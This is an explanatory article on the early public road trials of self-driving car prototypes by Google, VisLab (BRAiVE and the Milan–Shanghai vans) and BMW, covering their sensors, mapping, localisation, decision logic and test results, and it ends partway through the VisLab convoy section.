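# Early self-driving car prototypes and their public road trials: Google, VisLab's BRAiVE and BMW

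## The three programmes and the road tests before them

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using sensors and usually a map. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1970s. Between 2009 and 2016, three organisations took prototypes into ordinary traffic and showed them to the public: the internet company Google in California, the VisLab laboratory at the University of Parma in Italy, and the carmaker BMW in Munich. Google ran a fleet on Californian roads for years, VisLab sent a car named BRAiVE through Parma, and BMW sent a prototype up the A9 motorway. All three reported success, but they had different goals and very different budgets.

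### Aims and money

Google's project began in 2009, when co-founder Larry Page gave the go-ahead to Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford roboticist. It cost $1.1 billion up to the end of 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*. The figure became public by accident when Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, was suing Uber over trade secrets. Somebody blacked out every sum in a witness's testimony but missed one in a lawyer's question. Waymo was basing its damages claim on the total, so it had a reason to count every cost.

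According to AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010), Thrun said the project aimed to reduce accidents, give people more free time and lower carbon emissions. Chris Urmson, one of the project's engineers, told the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) that it was too soon to say whether the technology would become a fully robotic car, an accident-avoidance system or something else. By 2014 Google had decided on a fully self-driving car. Its *Just press go* announced prototypes with no steering wheel or pedals, and said the goal had always been vehicles that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving".

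VisLab worked on a far smaller scale. Alberto Broggi, a professor of computer engineering at Parma, turned the laboratory into a university spin-off company in 2009, according to IEEE.tv's *Alberto Broggi*. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a grant of €1,751,066 to the university for Broggi's work on autonomous vehicles, and up2europe's *Open intelligent systems for Future Autonomous Vehicles* gives its dates as December 2008 to October 2013. The project aimed to develop an open architecture, a common arrangement of sensors and software that any carmaker could adopt. The proposal described carmakers as extremely interested in such research but very cautious about paying for anything so long-term and risky, which largely explains the public funding.

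BMW wanted to know what its future driver-assistance systems might be able to do. In *Autonomes Fahren auf der Autobahn*, Rauch, Aeberhard and colleagues present the motorway car as a feasibility study by the company's research division. It grew out of two earlier projects, the TrackTrainer and the Emergency Stop Assistant. The TrackTrainer drove itself round racing circuits with no other traffic. The Emergency Stop Assistant, part of a programme with funding from the German research ministry, was meant to steer the car onto the hard shoulder and call for help if the driver fell ill, but BMW had shown it working only on test tracks with simulated traffic. The company's commitment later grew, and about 600 staff were working on highly automated driving by the end of 2016, according to Hung's 2017 company account, *Automated driving at the BMW Group*.

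These aims affect how to read the results. A motorway drive can teach a carmaker something useful about driver assistance even if a person must stay alert throughout, but a company that plans to remove the steering wheel has to prove much more.

| Date | Programme | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google | Page approves Thrun's project | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2009 | VisLab | Broggi founds the spin-off company | IEEE.tv |
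| July–October 2010 | VisLab | Four automated electric vans travel from Milan to Shanghai | CORDIS |
| October 2010 | Google | The company makes its project public, with over 140,000 miles driven | Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute |
| 16 June 2011 | BMW | A test car drives from Munich to Ingolstadt with no takeover | Rauch and colleagues |
| July 2013 | VisLab | BRAiVE drives from the university campus to the centre of Parma | CORDIS |
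| January 2014 | BMW | A prototype drifts round a Las Vegas racetrack under computer control | Hung |
| May 2014 | Google | The company announces prototypes without steering wheel or pedals | Google |
| January 2015 | BMW | The company shows an electric car that parks itself and avoids collisions on all sides | Hung |
| 2016 | BMW | Work begins with the chipmaker Intel and the camera-system maker Mobileye on a car for series production | Hung |

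VisLab's independence ended inside this period. The American chipmaker Ambarella (2015) bought the company for $30 million in cash.

### How a computer drives

All three teams split the driving task into roughly the same sequence of steps. Suppose a car on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry. The computer first locates the car, down to its lane and its position within that lane. It then perceives the surroundings, including the lane markings, the lorry ahead and a faster car behind in the next lane. Next it chooses a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, slowing down or waiting for a gap. If it chooses to overtake, it plans an exact curve into the next lane, with a speed for each point along it. Finally, it controls the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the car on that curve. The computer must repeat these steps often, with fresh measurements, because at 130 km/h, the top speed of BMW's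 system, a car covers about 36 metres every second.

An error early in the chain affects every later step. If the computer places the faster car one lane too far left, the overtaking lane looks empty, and even flawless planning and control will steer the car into a collision. Rauch and colleagues therefore judged their sensors by whether the measured positions were accurate enough to assign each vehicle reliably to its lane.

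The chain needs several kinds of sensor. Cameras are cheap and capture colour and paint, so software can use their images to read a traffic light or a lane marking and to tell a lorry from a pedestrian. With two cameras side by side, it can also work out an object's distance from its shift between the two pictures. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by that time and divided by two, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. Pulses sent in many directions build up an outline of everything nearby. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also gives the speed of approaching traffic, while ultrasonic sensors cover the area right beside the car.

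Satellite positioning (GPS and similar systems) gives a car's position. With a correction signal it can be accurate to centimetres, but only while reception is good. When BMW's engineers used high-grade equipment to record a motorway tunnel about a kilometre long, the computed position was off by up to 20 metres at the far end and the recorded lanes were in the wrong order. The team therefore combined satellite data with wheel measurements and with the lane markings and roadside barriers that the car's sensors detected.

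The computer can use those landmarks to find the car's position only if it has a record of where they stand, which the detailed map provides. The map also holds lanes and curves beyond the range of any sensor. The three teams took different approaches to mapping. In *PROUD*, VisLab's paper on its Parma test, Broggi, Cerri and colleagues (2015) describe Google's car as strongly dependent on a detailed map recorded on an earlier manual drive. BMW found no map on the market that was accurate enough and built its own by driving the same road repeatedly. VisLab took an openly licensed map, added notes on what lay ahead, such as a pedestrian crossing or a traffic light, and relied on the sensors for the rest.

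Broggi and colleagues concluded that precise three-dimensional maps are unnecessary. Their test supports this for one prepared route, but it doesn't show whether a car with so little prior information could be as reliable over thousands of hours as one with a detailed map. Depending on a detailed map also has a drawback, because the car can go only where somebody has made one and only while the road still matches it.

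### The person in the car

On almost all drives in this period, someone sat ready to take control. A safety driver is a trained person in the car whose job is to watch the system and take control when needed. A takeover is any moment when a person takes control from a car in autonomous mode, in which the computer controls the steering, throttle and brakes. A trial is strictly driverless only if nobody in the car has the job of driving or taking over; any other trial is supervised. Writers of the time used "driverless" more loosely. The D in PROUD, the name of VisLab's Parma test, stands for "Driverless" in the team's own paper, so it is worth checking who was on board in each trial and what they could do.

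A takeover does not always mean that the car failed. In October 2010, New York Times reporter John Markoff was riding in one of Google's cars when a cyclist ran a red light and the safety driver took the wheel. According to *Google robocar breakthrough* (Templeton, 2010), the sensor records later showed that the car had detected the bicycle and would probably have avoided it unaided. A cautious safety driver therefore adds unnecessary takeovers, and a drive may have no takeovers partly because the safety driver was willing to wait.

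Official terms for automated driving came late. The German federal road institute BASt's *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (2012) defined partial, high and full automation, and in January 2014 the engineering society SAE International issued the scale now in general use. Smith's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* lists its six levels as no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over within seconds when the system signals, and at level 5 the car never needs a driver. The names can mislead, because what BMW calls "highly automated" is level 3, while SAE's "high automation" is level 4. The levels describe how a system divides the work between person and computer, not how well it drives, so a prototype intended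 for level 4 may still need a safety driver to intervene every few miles.

### What earlier cars had proved

For decades, the main alternative to cars that could drive themselves on ordinary roads was to build guidance into the road. General Motors tested cars in the 1950s that followed a steel cable in the road surface, and as late as 1997 an American consortium demonstrated cars in San Diego that steered along a line of magnets. Nobody found the money or the agreement to rebuild the highways. Meanwhile, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a Mercedes van driving itself on motorways in the 1980s (Weber, 2014, *Where to?*), and a European research programme called PROMETHEUS took the work further.

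VisLab's ARGO, a converted Lancia saloon, came out of PROMETHEUS. Broggi coordinated the ARGO project. The team chose to keep the cost low, rely on no special road equipment, and use no sensors that emit signals, so the car used cameras and a PC to process the images. In the first week of June 1998 they drove it around the Italian motorway network.

Broggi and colleagues later wrote that ARGO covered more than 2,000 km in automatic mode, but the ARGO Project's own *Statistical analysis of the tour* gives a lower figure. Its seven legs add up to 1,860 km, with between 85 and 95 per cent of each in automatic mode, or roughly 1,690 km in all. The longest unbroken automatic stretch was 54.3 km. Tunnels, toll stations, road works and worn or missing lane markings account for much of the distance not driven automatically. "Automatic" may also have meant steering only, since an equipment list from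 the ARGO Project includes a motor to turn the steering column but no device to work the throttle or brakes. Even at the lower figure, ARGO showed that cheap cameras could keep a car in a motorway lane at around 90 km/h for tens of kilometres at a time, though the car depended heavily on clear lane markings.

The next advance came from desert races organised by DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could finish a long off-road course by itself, but the best entrants managed only a few miles. In 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanley, from Thrun's team at Stanford, came first, and two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh also finished. The organisers gave each vehicle its route as a series of satellite coordinates, and most obstacles were stationary, such as rocks, ditches, fences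 and utility poles. The race therefore showed that the vehicles could drive long distances and avoid obstacles, but provided little evidence of how they would handle traffic.

DARPA added traffic in its 2007 Urban Challenge. Vehicles drove more than 50 miles through a mock town, obeying traffic law among other robots and cars with human drivers. Carnegie Mellon's entry, Boss, won. According to Broggi and colleagues, the event was the first time autonomous vehicles had dealt with both kinds of traffic in an urban setting. However, the organisers controlled who was in the town.

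### From the races to the three programmes

Google hired people from the winning teams. According to Bilger's New Yorker essay *Auto Correct* (2013), Thrun recruited Urmson, who had helped lead the Carnegie Mellon teams, for software, Anthony Levandowski for hardware and Mike Montemerlo for digital maps. Levandowski and Montemerlo both appear on Stanford University's team list for the Urban Challenge. Eight of the roughly 15 people on Google's team in 2010 had ties to Carnegie Mellon. In 2008, Levandowski's Pribot, a Toyota Prius adapted to fetch pizza, had crossed the San Francisco Bay Bridge in a controlled trial, which helped persuade Google's founders that the idea was ready to pursue.

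Google took equipment and ideas from the races as well as people. Weber notes that most of the leading Urban Challenge cars carried a spinning lidar built by the loudspeaker maker Velodyne, which Google then adopted. Google's researchers also counted the value of maps among the main lessons of the races. They had to add things that a desert course had not required, and Urmson mentioned a video camera and new software for detecting traffic signals and pedestrians.

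The European teams drew more on their own earlier projects. VisLab's BRAiVE relied on cameras, as ARGO had, but also carried laser scanners. BMW took its methods for positioning and control from its racetrack car.

DARPA's race rules banned manual intervention, so observers could see when a vehicle failed to cope. On public roads, a responsible team had to have a safety driver ready to intervene, and an intervention hides what the car would have done next. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute reported in 2010 that Google's cars had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 with only slight help. A reader replied under Templeton's article that the only question that mattered was how often the cars would have crashed if people had trusted the computer. Templeton, an enthusiast for the technology, agreed that this was the most important question. It also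 applies to the trials on BMW's motorway and the streets of Parma. When the team has chosen the road and a person is ready to step in, it is unclear how much a successful drive in traffic can tell an observer.

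## How BMW built a car to drive itself on the motorway

BMW's engineers first built a car that followed a racing line round an empty circuit, then one that pulled over if its driver fell ill, and finally a 5 Series saloon that could drive and overtake in ordinary motorway traffic. Much of the saloon's technology came from the two earlier projects, which helps explain how the group went in 20 months from its first automated lap of the Nürburgring to a run up the A9 without the driver taking over.

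### The TrackTrainer

BMW built the TrackTrainer to teach people the racing line, the best path round a circuit. Waldmann and Niehues describe a three-stage course in *Der BMW TrackTrainer*. First, the car drives the whole lap by itself while the pupil sits behind the wheel. Next, the pupil steers, and the system gives feedback through sounds, displays and the feel of the controls. Finally, the pupil drives without help, and a trainer reviews the recorded data afterwards. According to Hung, a BMW 3 Series was already lapping the Hockenheim circuit by itself in 2006.

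The engineers based their accuracy target on professional drivers, who repeat their line to within about 40 cm. They allowed 30 cm of that for imperfect steering, which left 10 cm for errors in the car's measured position. These errors occur both when the team records the line and when the car follows it, so each measurement had to be accurate to 5 cm. The car also needed a new position 25 times a second, each no more than 40 milliseconds old. At 250 km/h, the highest speed in the specification, a car travels nearly three metres in 40 milliseconds.

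Satellite positioning combined with motion sensors could meet this target on open circuits. It failed on the Nordschleife, the long northern loop of the Nürburgring, where reception was poor and trees reflected the signals. The team therefore mapped the painted lines at the edge of the track in advance and added a camera to measure the car's distance from them. The camera was also unreliable because the paint was faint and dirty. Each method worked for only about half the lap, but together they covered enough of it. Whenever the software estimated that its position had become less accurate, it shifted the planned path towards the middle of the track and warned the driver. On 21 October 2009 the car completed the first automated lap of the Nordschleife.

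Waldmann and Niehues found that each method was available more than 90 per cent of the time on motorways. The computer could therefore usually compare the two and correct an error in either, whereas on the Nordschleife one method mostly filled the gaps in the other.

The TrackTrainer also supplied a way of steering. At each moment the computer looked up the coming bends and slopes in the map and chose the steering angles with the lowest total penalty over a fixed stretch ahead. In simplified form the penalty is

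J = ½ Σ (Q·y² + S·u²),

where y is the car's deviation from the planned path at each time step, u is the steering angle, and Q and S set how heavily each counts. A large Q keeps the car closer to the path, and a large S makes the steering gentler. Since the map showed each bend in advance, the computer could begin to turn before any error had built up. In tests the car stayed within 30 cm of its path in moderately fast driving and within 50 cm at the limit of grip.

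### The Emergency Stop Assistant

Unlike the TrackTrainer, the Emergency Stop Assistant could not count on an empty road or a driver fit to take over. Medical sensors were to trigger it when they detected a crisis such as a heart attack. According to BMW's announcement, El-Sherif's *Stopping safely in an emergency*, the work was part of SmartSenior, a German research project on services for older people, which had 29 partners and €25 million of public money. Siemens and the Charité hospital in Berlin led the medical monitoring.

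An unconscious driver can neither watch the system nor take over if it fails. Kämpchen, Waldmann and colleagues concluded in *Umfelderfassung für den Nothalteassistenten* that the automation had to be extremely reliable and had to keep working without a break once it had started. This requirement was stricter than the one for the later motorway car, which always had a capable driver at the wheel, but the Emergency Stop Assistant had to work only until the car had stopped.

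How the car should stop depends on the traffic and the weather. On a quiet road, it should cross to the hard shoulder, changing lanes several times if necessary. In denser traffic, it has to head for a gap and may need other drivers to make room. In a jam, reaching the shoulder has little point because everyone is moving slowly, so the car should brake to a halt in its own lane. It should do the same when the weather is so bad that its sensors cannot confirm the next lane is free.

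The test car needed a view in every direction, which no earlier BMW project had required. It had a radar, a laser scanner and a camera at the front, and two radars and a laser scanner at the back. One laser scanner on each side covered about 160 degrees. Laser scanners could also pick out lane markings up to about 30 metres ahead, because white paint reflects more light than asphalt.

The team used an occupancy grid to map stationary obstacles. The software divides the ground around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A works vehicle parked on the road appears as a block of occupied cells in one lane. The engineers assumed that no people or animals would be on the carriageway, and at first they did not account for altered lane layouts at roadworks.

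Nichol (2010) reported that BMW demonstrated the prototype at motorway speed in October 2010, with a Siemens heart monitor on the driver. In a demonstration described by Automotive Fleet, a writer from Popular Mechanics pretended to have a heart attack at about 60 mph on a simulated motorway. The car moved round the traffic and stopped on the shoulder. Only two other vehicles were nearby, so the demonstration did not test whether the car could find a gap in heavy traffic, which the engineers considered much harder.

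### Working out the car's position

The automated 5 Series combined these two lines of work. According to Overall's *Ready for takeover!*, BMW's 2011 press release, the driver switched the system on with a button and the computer took over the steering, accelerator and brakes. A motorway has several narrow lanes, slip roads, interchanges and tunnels, whereas a circuit is usually one wide lane, so the computer needed a position accurate to centimetres over much longer distances and with far fewer gaps.

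Rauch and colleagues estimated the car's position by combining satellite data with the car's measured distance and angle to the mapped lane markings and barriers. They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from imperfect measurements.

A Kalman filter repeatedly predicts the car's new position from its last position and its motion, then corrects the prediction with the latest measurements, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty. In an invented example, the satellite position and the map place the car 1.80 metres from the left-hand marking, with a typical error of 20 cm, while the camera places it at 1.60 metres, with a typical error of 5 cm. The filter weights each measurement in proportion to one divided by its error squared, so the camera gets 16 times the weight. The combined estimate is about 1.61 metres, with a typical error slightly under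 5 cm. If satellite reception gets worse, the expected error of the satellite measurement grows and the filter automatically gives it less weight.

### Learning the map from repeated drives

The engineers needed the car's exact position to record the lane markings on the detailed map, but they also needed the markings to work out that position. Roboticists call this circular problem simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), and BMW used a variant called GraphSLAM.

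Cars from the test fleet drove the same stretch several times, recording satellite positions, wheel movements and every marking or barrier their sensors detected. A computer then turned the recordings into a graph, a network of points and links. Some points represented the car's positions along each drive, others represented the markings and barriers, and the links held measurements between them. For example, the wheel sensors might show that one position was 10 metres beyond the previous one, and a laser scanner might show a barrier four metres to the car's right. Where cars recorded the same marking on two drives, the software linked the two records.

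No layout of the points fits every measurement exactly. The software therefore looks for the layout with the smallest total disagreement, which in the usual form of the method is

Σ (measured value − value implied by the layout)² ÷ (expected error)².

GraphSLAM gives more weight to precise measurements, as the Kalman filter does, but it processes all the drives together after they have finished. A measurement from the end of a drive can therefore correct an error near its beginning.

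This is useful in places like the kilometre-long tunnel where BMW's raw positions were up to 20 metres out. The wheel measurements limited how far and in what direction the car could have moved, and markings shared by several drives linked their paths. Rauch and colleagues report that the finished map had the lanes in the right order and place, but they give no figure for the remaining error.

### Turning twelve sensors into one list

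The motorway car had up to 12 sensors to detect other vehicles: four laser scanners, three radars, four ultrasonic sensors and a camera. BMW built them into the bodywork and chose models as close as possible to those in production cars. According to the release from Overall, at least two different kinds of measurement covered every direction, so the car no longer relied on a single scanner at each side.

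When sensors overlap, the same lorry may appear in three or four sets of data in slightly different places. BMW dealt with this in three stages. First, each sensor's software produced a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The second stage matched the entries for the same vehicle and merged the lists into one. Finally, the driving software used the map to assign each vehicle on the merged list to a lane.

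Successive reports from one sensor contain much of the same information, so averaging them would make the merged estimate seem more certain than it is. The team's method, information matrix fusion, subtracts what a sensor has already contributed before adding its new report.

The computer also has to determine whether an object is there, since reflections can cause false detections. BMW used Dempster–Shafer theory for this, a way of combining evidence that lets part of each judgement remain undecided. Suppose a radar gives 60 per cent support to a car being there and leaves 40 per cent undecided, while an independent laser scanner gives 70 per cent support and leaves 30 per cent undecided. Combining them reduces the undecided part to 40 per cent of 30 per cent, or 12 per cent, and raises the support for a car to 88 per cent.

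Merging finished lists lets engineers replace a sensor without rewriting the driving software, but each sensor's software may discard detail that would have helped the others. Aeberhard (2017), in *Object-level fusion for surround environment perception in automated driving applications*, tested the approach on a car with 12 sensors and found that it tracked the movement of objects about as well as a single filter working from lower-level sensor data.

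BMW engineer Michael Aeberhard told the motoring journalist Taylor (2013, *BMW Autonomous driving*) that by 2013 the car could detect vehicles 150 to 200 metres ahead and lane markings up to 80 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the car would cover 200 metres in about five and a half seconds.

### Overtaking a lorry, state by state

The computer in BMW's car chose what to do using two linked state machines, one that controlled steering and one that controlled speed. A state machine is a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and follows rules for moving between them.

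The steering machine had eight states: off, lane keeping, and separate left and right states for approaching a gap, changing lane and aborting a lane change. The speed machine had five: off, holding the driver's chosen speed, following another vehicle at a safe distance, approaching a gap, and "critical control", which permitted harder braking or acceleration in an emergency.

To select a state, the computer divided the space around the car into eight areas and marked each one as free or occupied. It allowed for errors in the measured positions of other vehicles and predicted how they would move, so an area could count as occupied because a fast car was about to enter it. *Highly Automated Driving on Freeways in Real Traffic Using a Probabilistic Framework* (Ardelt, Coester and Kaempchen, 2012) describes the decision method.

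Suppose the driver has chosen 130 km/h and the car comes up behind a lorry doing 85 while a faster car approaches in the left-hand lane.

| What happens | Steering state | Speed state |
|---|---|---|
| The road ahead is clear | Lane keeping | Hold the chosen speed |
| The car catches up with the lorry | Lane keeping | Follow the lorry at a safe distance |
| The computer selects overtaking, but the faster car blocks the left lane | Approach a gap, left | Approach a gap |
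| The faster car passes and leaves room | Change lane, left | Follow the nearest vehicle ahead in the left lane |
| The car is in the left lane and the road ahead clears | Lane keeping | Hold the chosen speed |
| The lorry is safely behind | Change lane, right | Hold the chosen speed |

The car could adjust its speed to line up with a gap. It could also move towards one side of its lane to show other drivers that it intended to change lanes, as many people do. If another vehicle got in the way during the lane change, the steering machine switched to the abort state and took the car back to its original lane. A vehicle cutting in sharply would trigger critical control.

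The team had trouble with slip roads early in the project because vehicles joining the motorway need room to merge. They solved this by making the car let those vehicles in, and it could change lanes to give them more space.

### From the test track to the A9

BMW tested the complete system on a closed track with other vehicles before taking it into traffic. In one test, a second car overtook the prototype and passed through the range of the rear, side and front sensors, nine of which detected it. Both cars carried reference equipment accurate to about 2 cm, so Rauch and colleagues could compare the detected position with the true one.

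The error in the other car's measured position was mostly under 0.5 metres along the direction of travel. The sideways error was under 0.2 metres when the car was in front of or behind the prototype, which is easily accurate enough to assign it to a lane about 3.5 metres wide. Both errors grew while the car was alongside. Accuracy there is important for a lane change, although a car directly alongside blocks the change even if its measured position is slightly off. The published measurements cover only this manoeuvre with one other car, and do not show how accurate the system was in rain or among several lorries.

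The team then tried to get the car from Munich to Ingolstadt without the driver taking over, and first succeeded on 16 June 2011. The car covered about 65 km in about 40 minutes, an average of nearly 100 km/h, on a motorway with two to four lanes in each direction. Traffic was dense throughout but never stopped. The car made 32 automatic lane changes, about one every 75 seconds.

The car did not have to abort any of its 32 lane changes, which Rauch and colleagues regard as evidence that the computer timed them reliably. That is a fair reading, but the drive therefore never tested the abort state in traffic. BMW had begun motorway tests that spring, and the engineers do not report how many earlier attempts at the route had ended with the driver taking over. A single drive of 65 km is far too short to measure a crash rate.

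Nico Kämpchen, the project manager, stressed in the 2011 release that the driver remained responsible at all times and had to watch the road constantly. When Taylor rode in the car two years later, it also had a large red emergency stop button on the console.

BMW's publicity usually named Nuremberg as the destination instead of Ingolstadt. The release opens with the A9 "from Munich to Nuremberg", and Taylor wrote that BMW had sent a car from one city to the other with no driver intervention. Nuremberg is roughly 170 km from Munich by road, more than twice the distance that Rauch and colleagues document. BMW's 2013 announcement of its work with Continental, El-Sherif's *Heading for Europe's motorways in a highly automated BMW*, was worded more carefully and placed the test "between Munich and Nuremberg". Ingolstadt lies between the two cities, but a reader could easily take the phrase to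 mean the whole journey. The engineers' paper records no drive to Nuremberg without a takeover.

### What the car could not handle

Rauch and colleagues acknowledged that the system could neither recognise roadworks nor drive through them. The drive on 16 June therefore depended on a route without roadworks that would have forced a takeover.

Roadworks interfere with several parts of the system at once. Temporary lanes do not match the stored map, old and new markings can appear side by side, and barriers may stand where the map shows open road. Kämpchen explained in the 2011 release that roadworks vary so much that it was hard to detect them, locate the car within them and choose the right response. He listed roadworks and motorway junctions among the team's next tasks.

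Rauch and colleagues also listed rarer events, such as cargo lost from a lorry or a burst lorry tyre. These call for a quick response that fits the situation, and the engineers expected them to become one of the main challenges for automated driving. Part of the difficulty was that the software could choose only from the states its designers had provided, so it could not improvise as a person can. Its state machines had states for changing lanes and braking hard, but none for swerving round an object within the lane. The engineers added that the law would have to change before carmakers could sell highly automated systems.

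### More kilometres and the Continental partnership

The team continued testing on the motorways around Munich. The 2011 release, which BMWBlog (2011) republished on 30 August, gives a total of nearly 5,000 test kilometres. El-Sherif's announcement with Continental put the figure at about 10,000, and Taylor heard the same number in June 2013. Rauch and colleagues wrote that the car had covered several thousand kilometres without driver intervention since the first successful run. None of these sources gives the number of takeovers, so the takeover rate cannot be calculated.

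BMW made progress on one of its two next tasks in June 2013, when its research cars automatically changed from one motorway to another at interchanges, according to company text on the website BMW-SG. Taylor was riding in the car when it took an exit at an interchange and merged into heavy traffic on the other side without any input from Aeberhard in the driver's seat.

In January 2013 BMW signed an agreement with Continental, a large German car-parts supplier, to develop the technology together until the end of 2014. The partners planned to build several prototypes with nearly production-ready equipment and have trained drivers test them on German and other European motorways. The tests were to include interchanges, toll stations, national borders and roadworks, which the 2011 car could not manage. The partners aimed to have highly automated functions ready for use from 2020. ITS International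 reported that Elmar Degenhart, Continental's chief executive, called the automation of driving a gradual process that would take more than ten years. The later text on BMW-SG gives 2015 as the date for a fleet trial.

*Experience, Results and Lessons Learned from Automated Driving on Germany's Highways* (Aeberhard, Rauch and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's purpose as finding out which technologies automated driving needs, and gives the distance driven only as thousands of kilometres. Aeberhard had told Taylor that the group surprised some colleagues at BMW by reaching its goal with so many production parts.

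BMW had also built a second-generation research car by then, based on the 3 Series GT. According to OSRF's *Michael Aeberhard (BMW): Automated Driving with ROS at BMW* (2016), the engineers added four low-profile laser scanners and a long-range radar to the model's existing cameras and radar. They also moved their software to ROS, an open-source framework that many robotics researchers use. Aeberhard, Kühbeck and colleagues explained in their 2015 conference talk, *Automated Driving with ROS at BMW*, that ROS gave them ready-made tools and made it easier to work with universities. They could also connect the same driving software to either a simulator or the car.

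BMW planned to use a prototype in AdaptIVe, a European research project with 30 partners and a budget of €25 million that ran from January 2014 to June 2017. BMW intended to demonstrate conditional automation (SAE level 3) on motorways.

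## How VisLab tested BRAiVE and the vans built from it

VisLab had far less money than Google and built its prototype, BRAiVE (short for "brain-drive"), around sensors that a carmaker might be able to afford in an ordinary model. The team tested the technology in Rome in 2009, on a journey to China in 2010 and in Parma in 2013.

### Cheap sensors hidden in the bodywork

VisLab started designing BRAiVE in 2008 and finished the car in mid-2009, according to the trade magazine Imaging and Machine Vision Europe. The magazine's *Intelligent vehicle uses vision for perception capabilities* lists ten cameras, four laser scanners, a satellite receiver and a unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Its computer could control the steering, throttle and brakes electronically. BRAiVE also had ordinary assistance functions, such as recognising road signs and helping the driver park.

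In *Extensive Tests of Autonomous Driving Technologies* (2013), Broggi, Buzzoni and colleagues contrasted BRAiVE's low-cost sensors with the "expensive and invasive sensors" on many other autonomous vehicles. The best-known example was the Velodyne lidar on the roof of Google's car.

Cameras also gave the designers more freedom in where to put sensors. In *VIAC*, their first results paper on the journey to China, Bertozzi, Bombini and colleagues point out that a camera can go inside the cabin, on the roof or within a headlight. A longer-range laser scanner usually has to sit behind the front bumper, where stones and debris hit it. On BRAiVE the team hid every sensor and cable, and moved the motors that operated the controls into the engine bay.

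Broggi accepted that the Velodyne scanner was the better sensor. In Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *On the road* (August 2013), he said it produced a much more detailed three-dimensional picture and worked at night, whereas BRAiVE's sensors needed light. VisLab wanted to see how closely a pair of cameras could match that picture. Broggi did not expect roof-mounted lidar to stay in use, because it disrupted the vehicle's design too much.

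The geometry of two cameras explains part of the gap. The computer finds the distance Z to an object from

Z = f·B ÷ d,

where f is the focal length of the lenses, B is the spacing between the cameras and d is the object's shift between the two images. BRAiVE's front cameras had 6 mm lenses and sat 40 cm apart, so an object 4 metres away shifted by 0.6 mm on the image sensor and an object 80 metres away by only 0.03 mm. At 80 metres, an error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre in the shift puts the object two metres out of place. For a given error in the shift, the error in distance grows with the square of the distance. Broggi and colleagues measured errors of about 1 cm at 4 metres and 2 metres at 80 metres. A laser scanner avoids this problem because it times each pulse directly.

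Brad Templeton, who had written about Google's tests in 2010, thought VisLab was wrong to focus on low cost and hidden sensors at this stage. Templeton (2013) argued in *Vislab does successful test on real streets* that lasers would get cheaper and smaller. The first buyers would want the best technology, not the cheapest, and would even want the car to look unusual. VisLab's goals would become good ones once such cars had been on the road for five to ten years. When a reader commented that Google's cars would never succeed with such expensive equipment, Templeton compared this to dismissing hard drives as too expensive in the 1980s.

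The disagreement was partly about who would buy the technology. VisLab hoped to supply carmakers, who care about the cost of every part in a mass-produced model and about how the car looks. A company running its own small fleet could pay more per car and wait for prices to fall, which suited Google. Templeton's argument is persuasive for a first generation of cars, when nobody yet knows how good the sensors have to be. If a car with cheap sensors fails, its designers have to work out whether the sensors or the software caused the failure.

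BRAiVE used laser scanners as well as cameras, and it relied mainly on the scanners at roundabouts. It therefore did not prove that cameras alone were enough for a car to drive itself.

### The Rome drive

In October 2009 BRAiVE drove autonomously from the Capitoline Hill to the Colosseum. *The VIAC Challenge*, by Bertozzi, Bombini and colleagues, describes the route as having narrow roads with pedestrians and traffic. On 29 October the mayor of Rome announced the planned journey to China at a press conference, then left in BRAiVE.

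The team's papers on the China journey report no speed, distance or number of takeovers for the Rome drive, so it is hard to learn much from it. Bertozzi and colleagues at VisLab wrote in their results paper that BRAiVE had performed well, but only in very well structured scenarios and predictable conditions, and that more tests like these would teach them little. They wanted at least a month of continuous driving on real roads, in varied weather, light and traffic.

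Bertozzi, Broggi and colleagues write in *VIAC Expedition Toward Autonomous Mobility* that people in their field were always asked whether a car that worked in demonstrations could also handle everyday traffic. They got the idea for how to answer from Marco Polo's journey along the Silk Routes, and chose Shanghai as their destination because of the 2010 World Expo there.

### Four electric vans

VisLab chose the Piaggio Porter, a small electric van. It suited the Expo's theme of better cities, and the team could control it without a carmaker's secret codes. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the engineers moved part of BRAiVE's technology into five vans, one as a prototype and four for the journey.

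The conversion was simple and robust. A small circuit imitated the accelerator pedal's electrical signal. An electric motor made for automatically steered tractors turned the steering wheel, and another motor pushed the brake pedal. The driver could stop the steering motor by turning the wheel hard enough, and could press the brake whether or not the computer was braking.

Each van had seven cameras, five facing forwards and two backwards, and four laser scanners. Two of the forward cameras formed a stereo pair about 80 cm apart, twice the spacing later used on BRAiVE. By the formula above, doubling the spacing halves the error at any given distance if the lenses are the same. The other three forward cameras together produced a single 180-degree view ahead. One scanner pointed down at the road just in front of the van to find ditches and bumps, which BRAiVE had never had to handle. Appearance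 no longer mattered, so the engineers left the equipment exposed to make it easier to repair on a roadside in Siberia. A solar panel on the roof powered the sensors and computers, leaving the main batteries for driving.

Before departure, the team measured how far a van strayed sideways from its intended path. Over six laps of the campus, following a recorded series of satellite navigation positions, it strayed an average of 13 cm at an average speed of 26 km/h. When it followed another van on urban and rural roads, the average was 17 cm at 28 km/h. The engineers attributed the increase to the van deliberately leaving the other's path to go around obstacles. Each test lasted just over 20 minutes.

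### How one van followed another

The vans travelled in pairs because no map covered the whole route. The people in the first van, the leader, took control wherever they had to choose a road. At a fork on a country road in Kazakhstan, for example, the van's computer would have had no way to determine which branch led to China. On a motorway, where there was no choice to make, they could let the leader drive itself.

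As it drove, the leader radioed its satellite-measured positions to the second van, the follower, which used them as a trail of points to drive along. The trail was only a rough guide. In many areas the vans had no correction signal, so a point could easily lie outside the lane or off the road.

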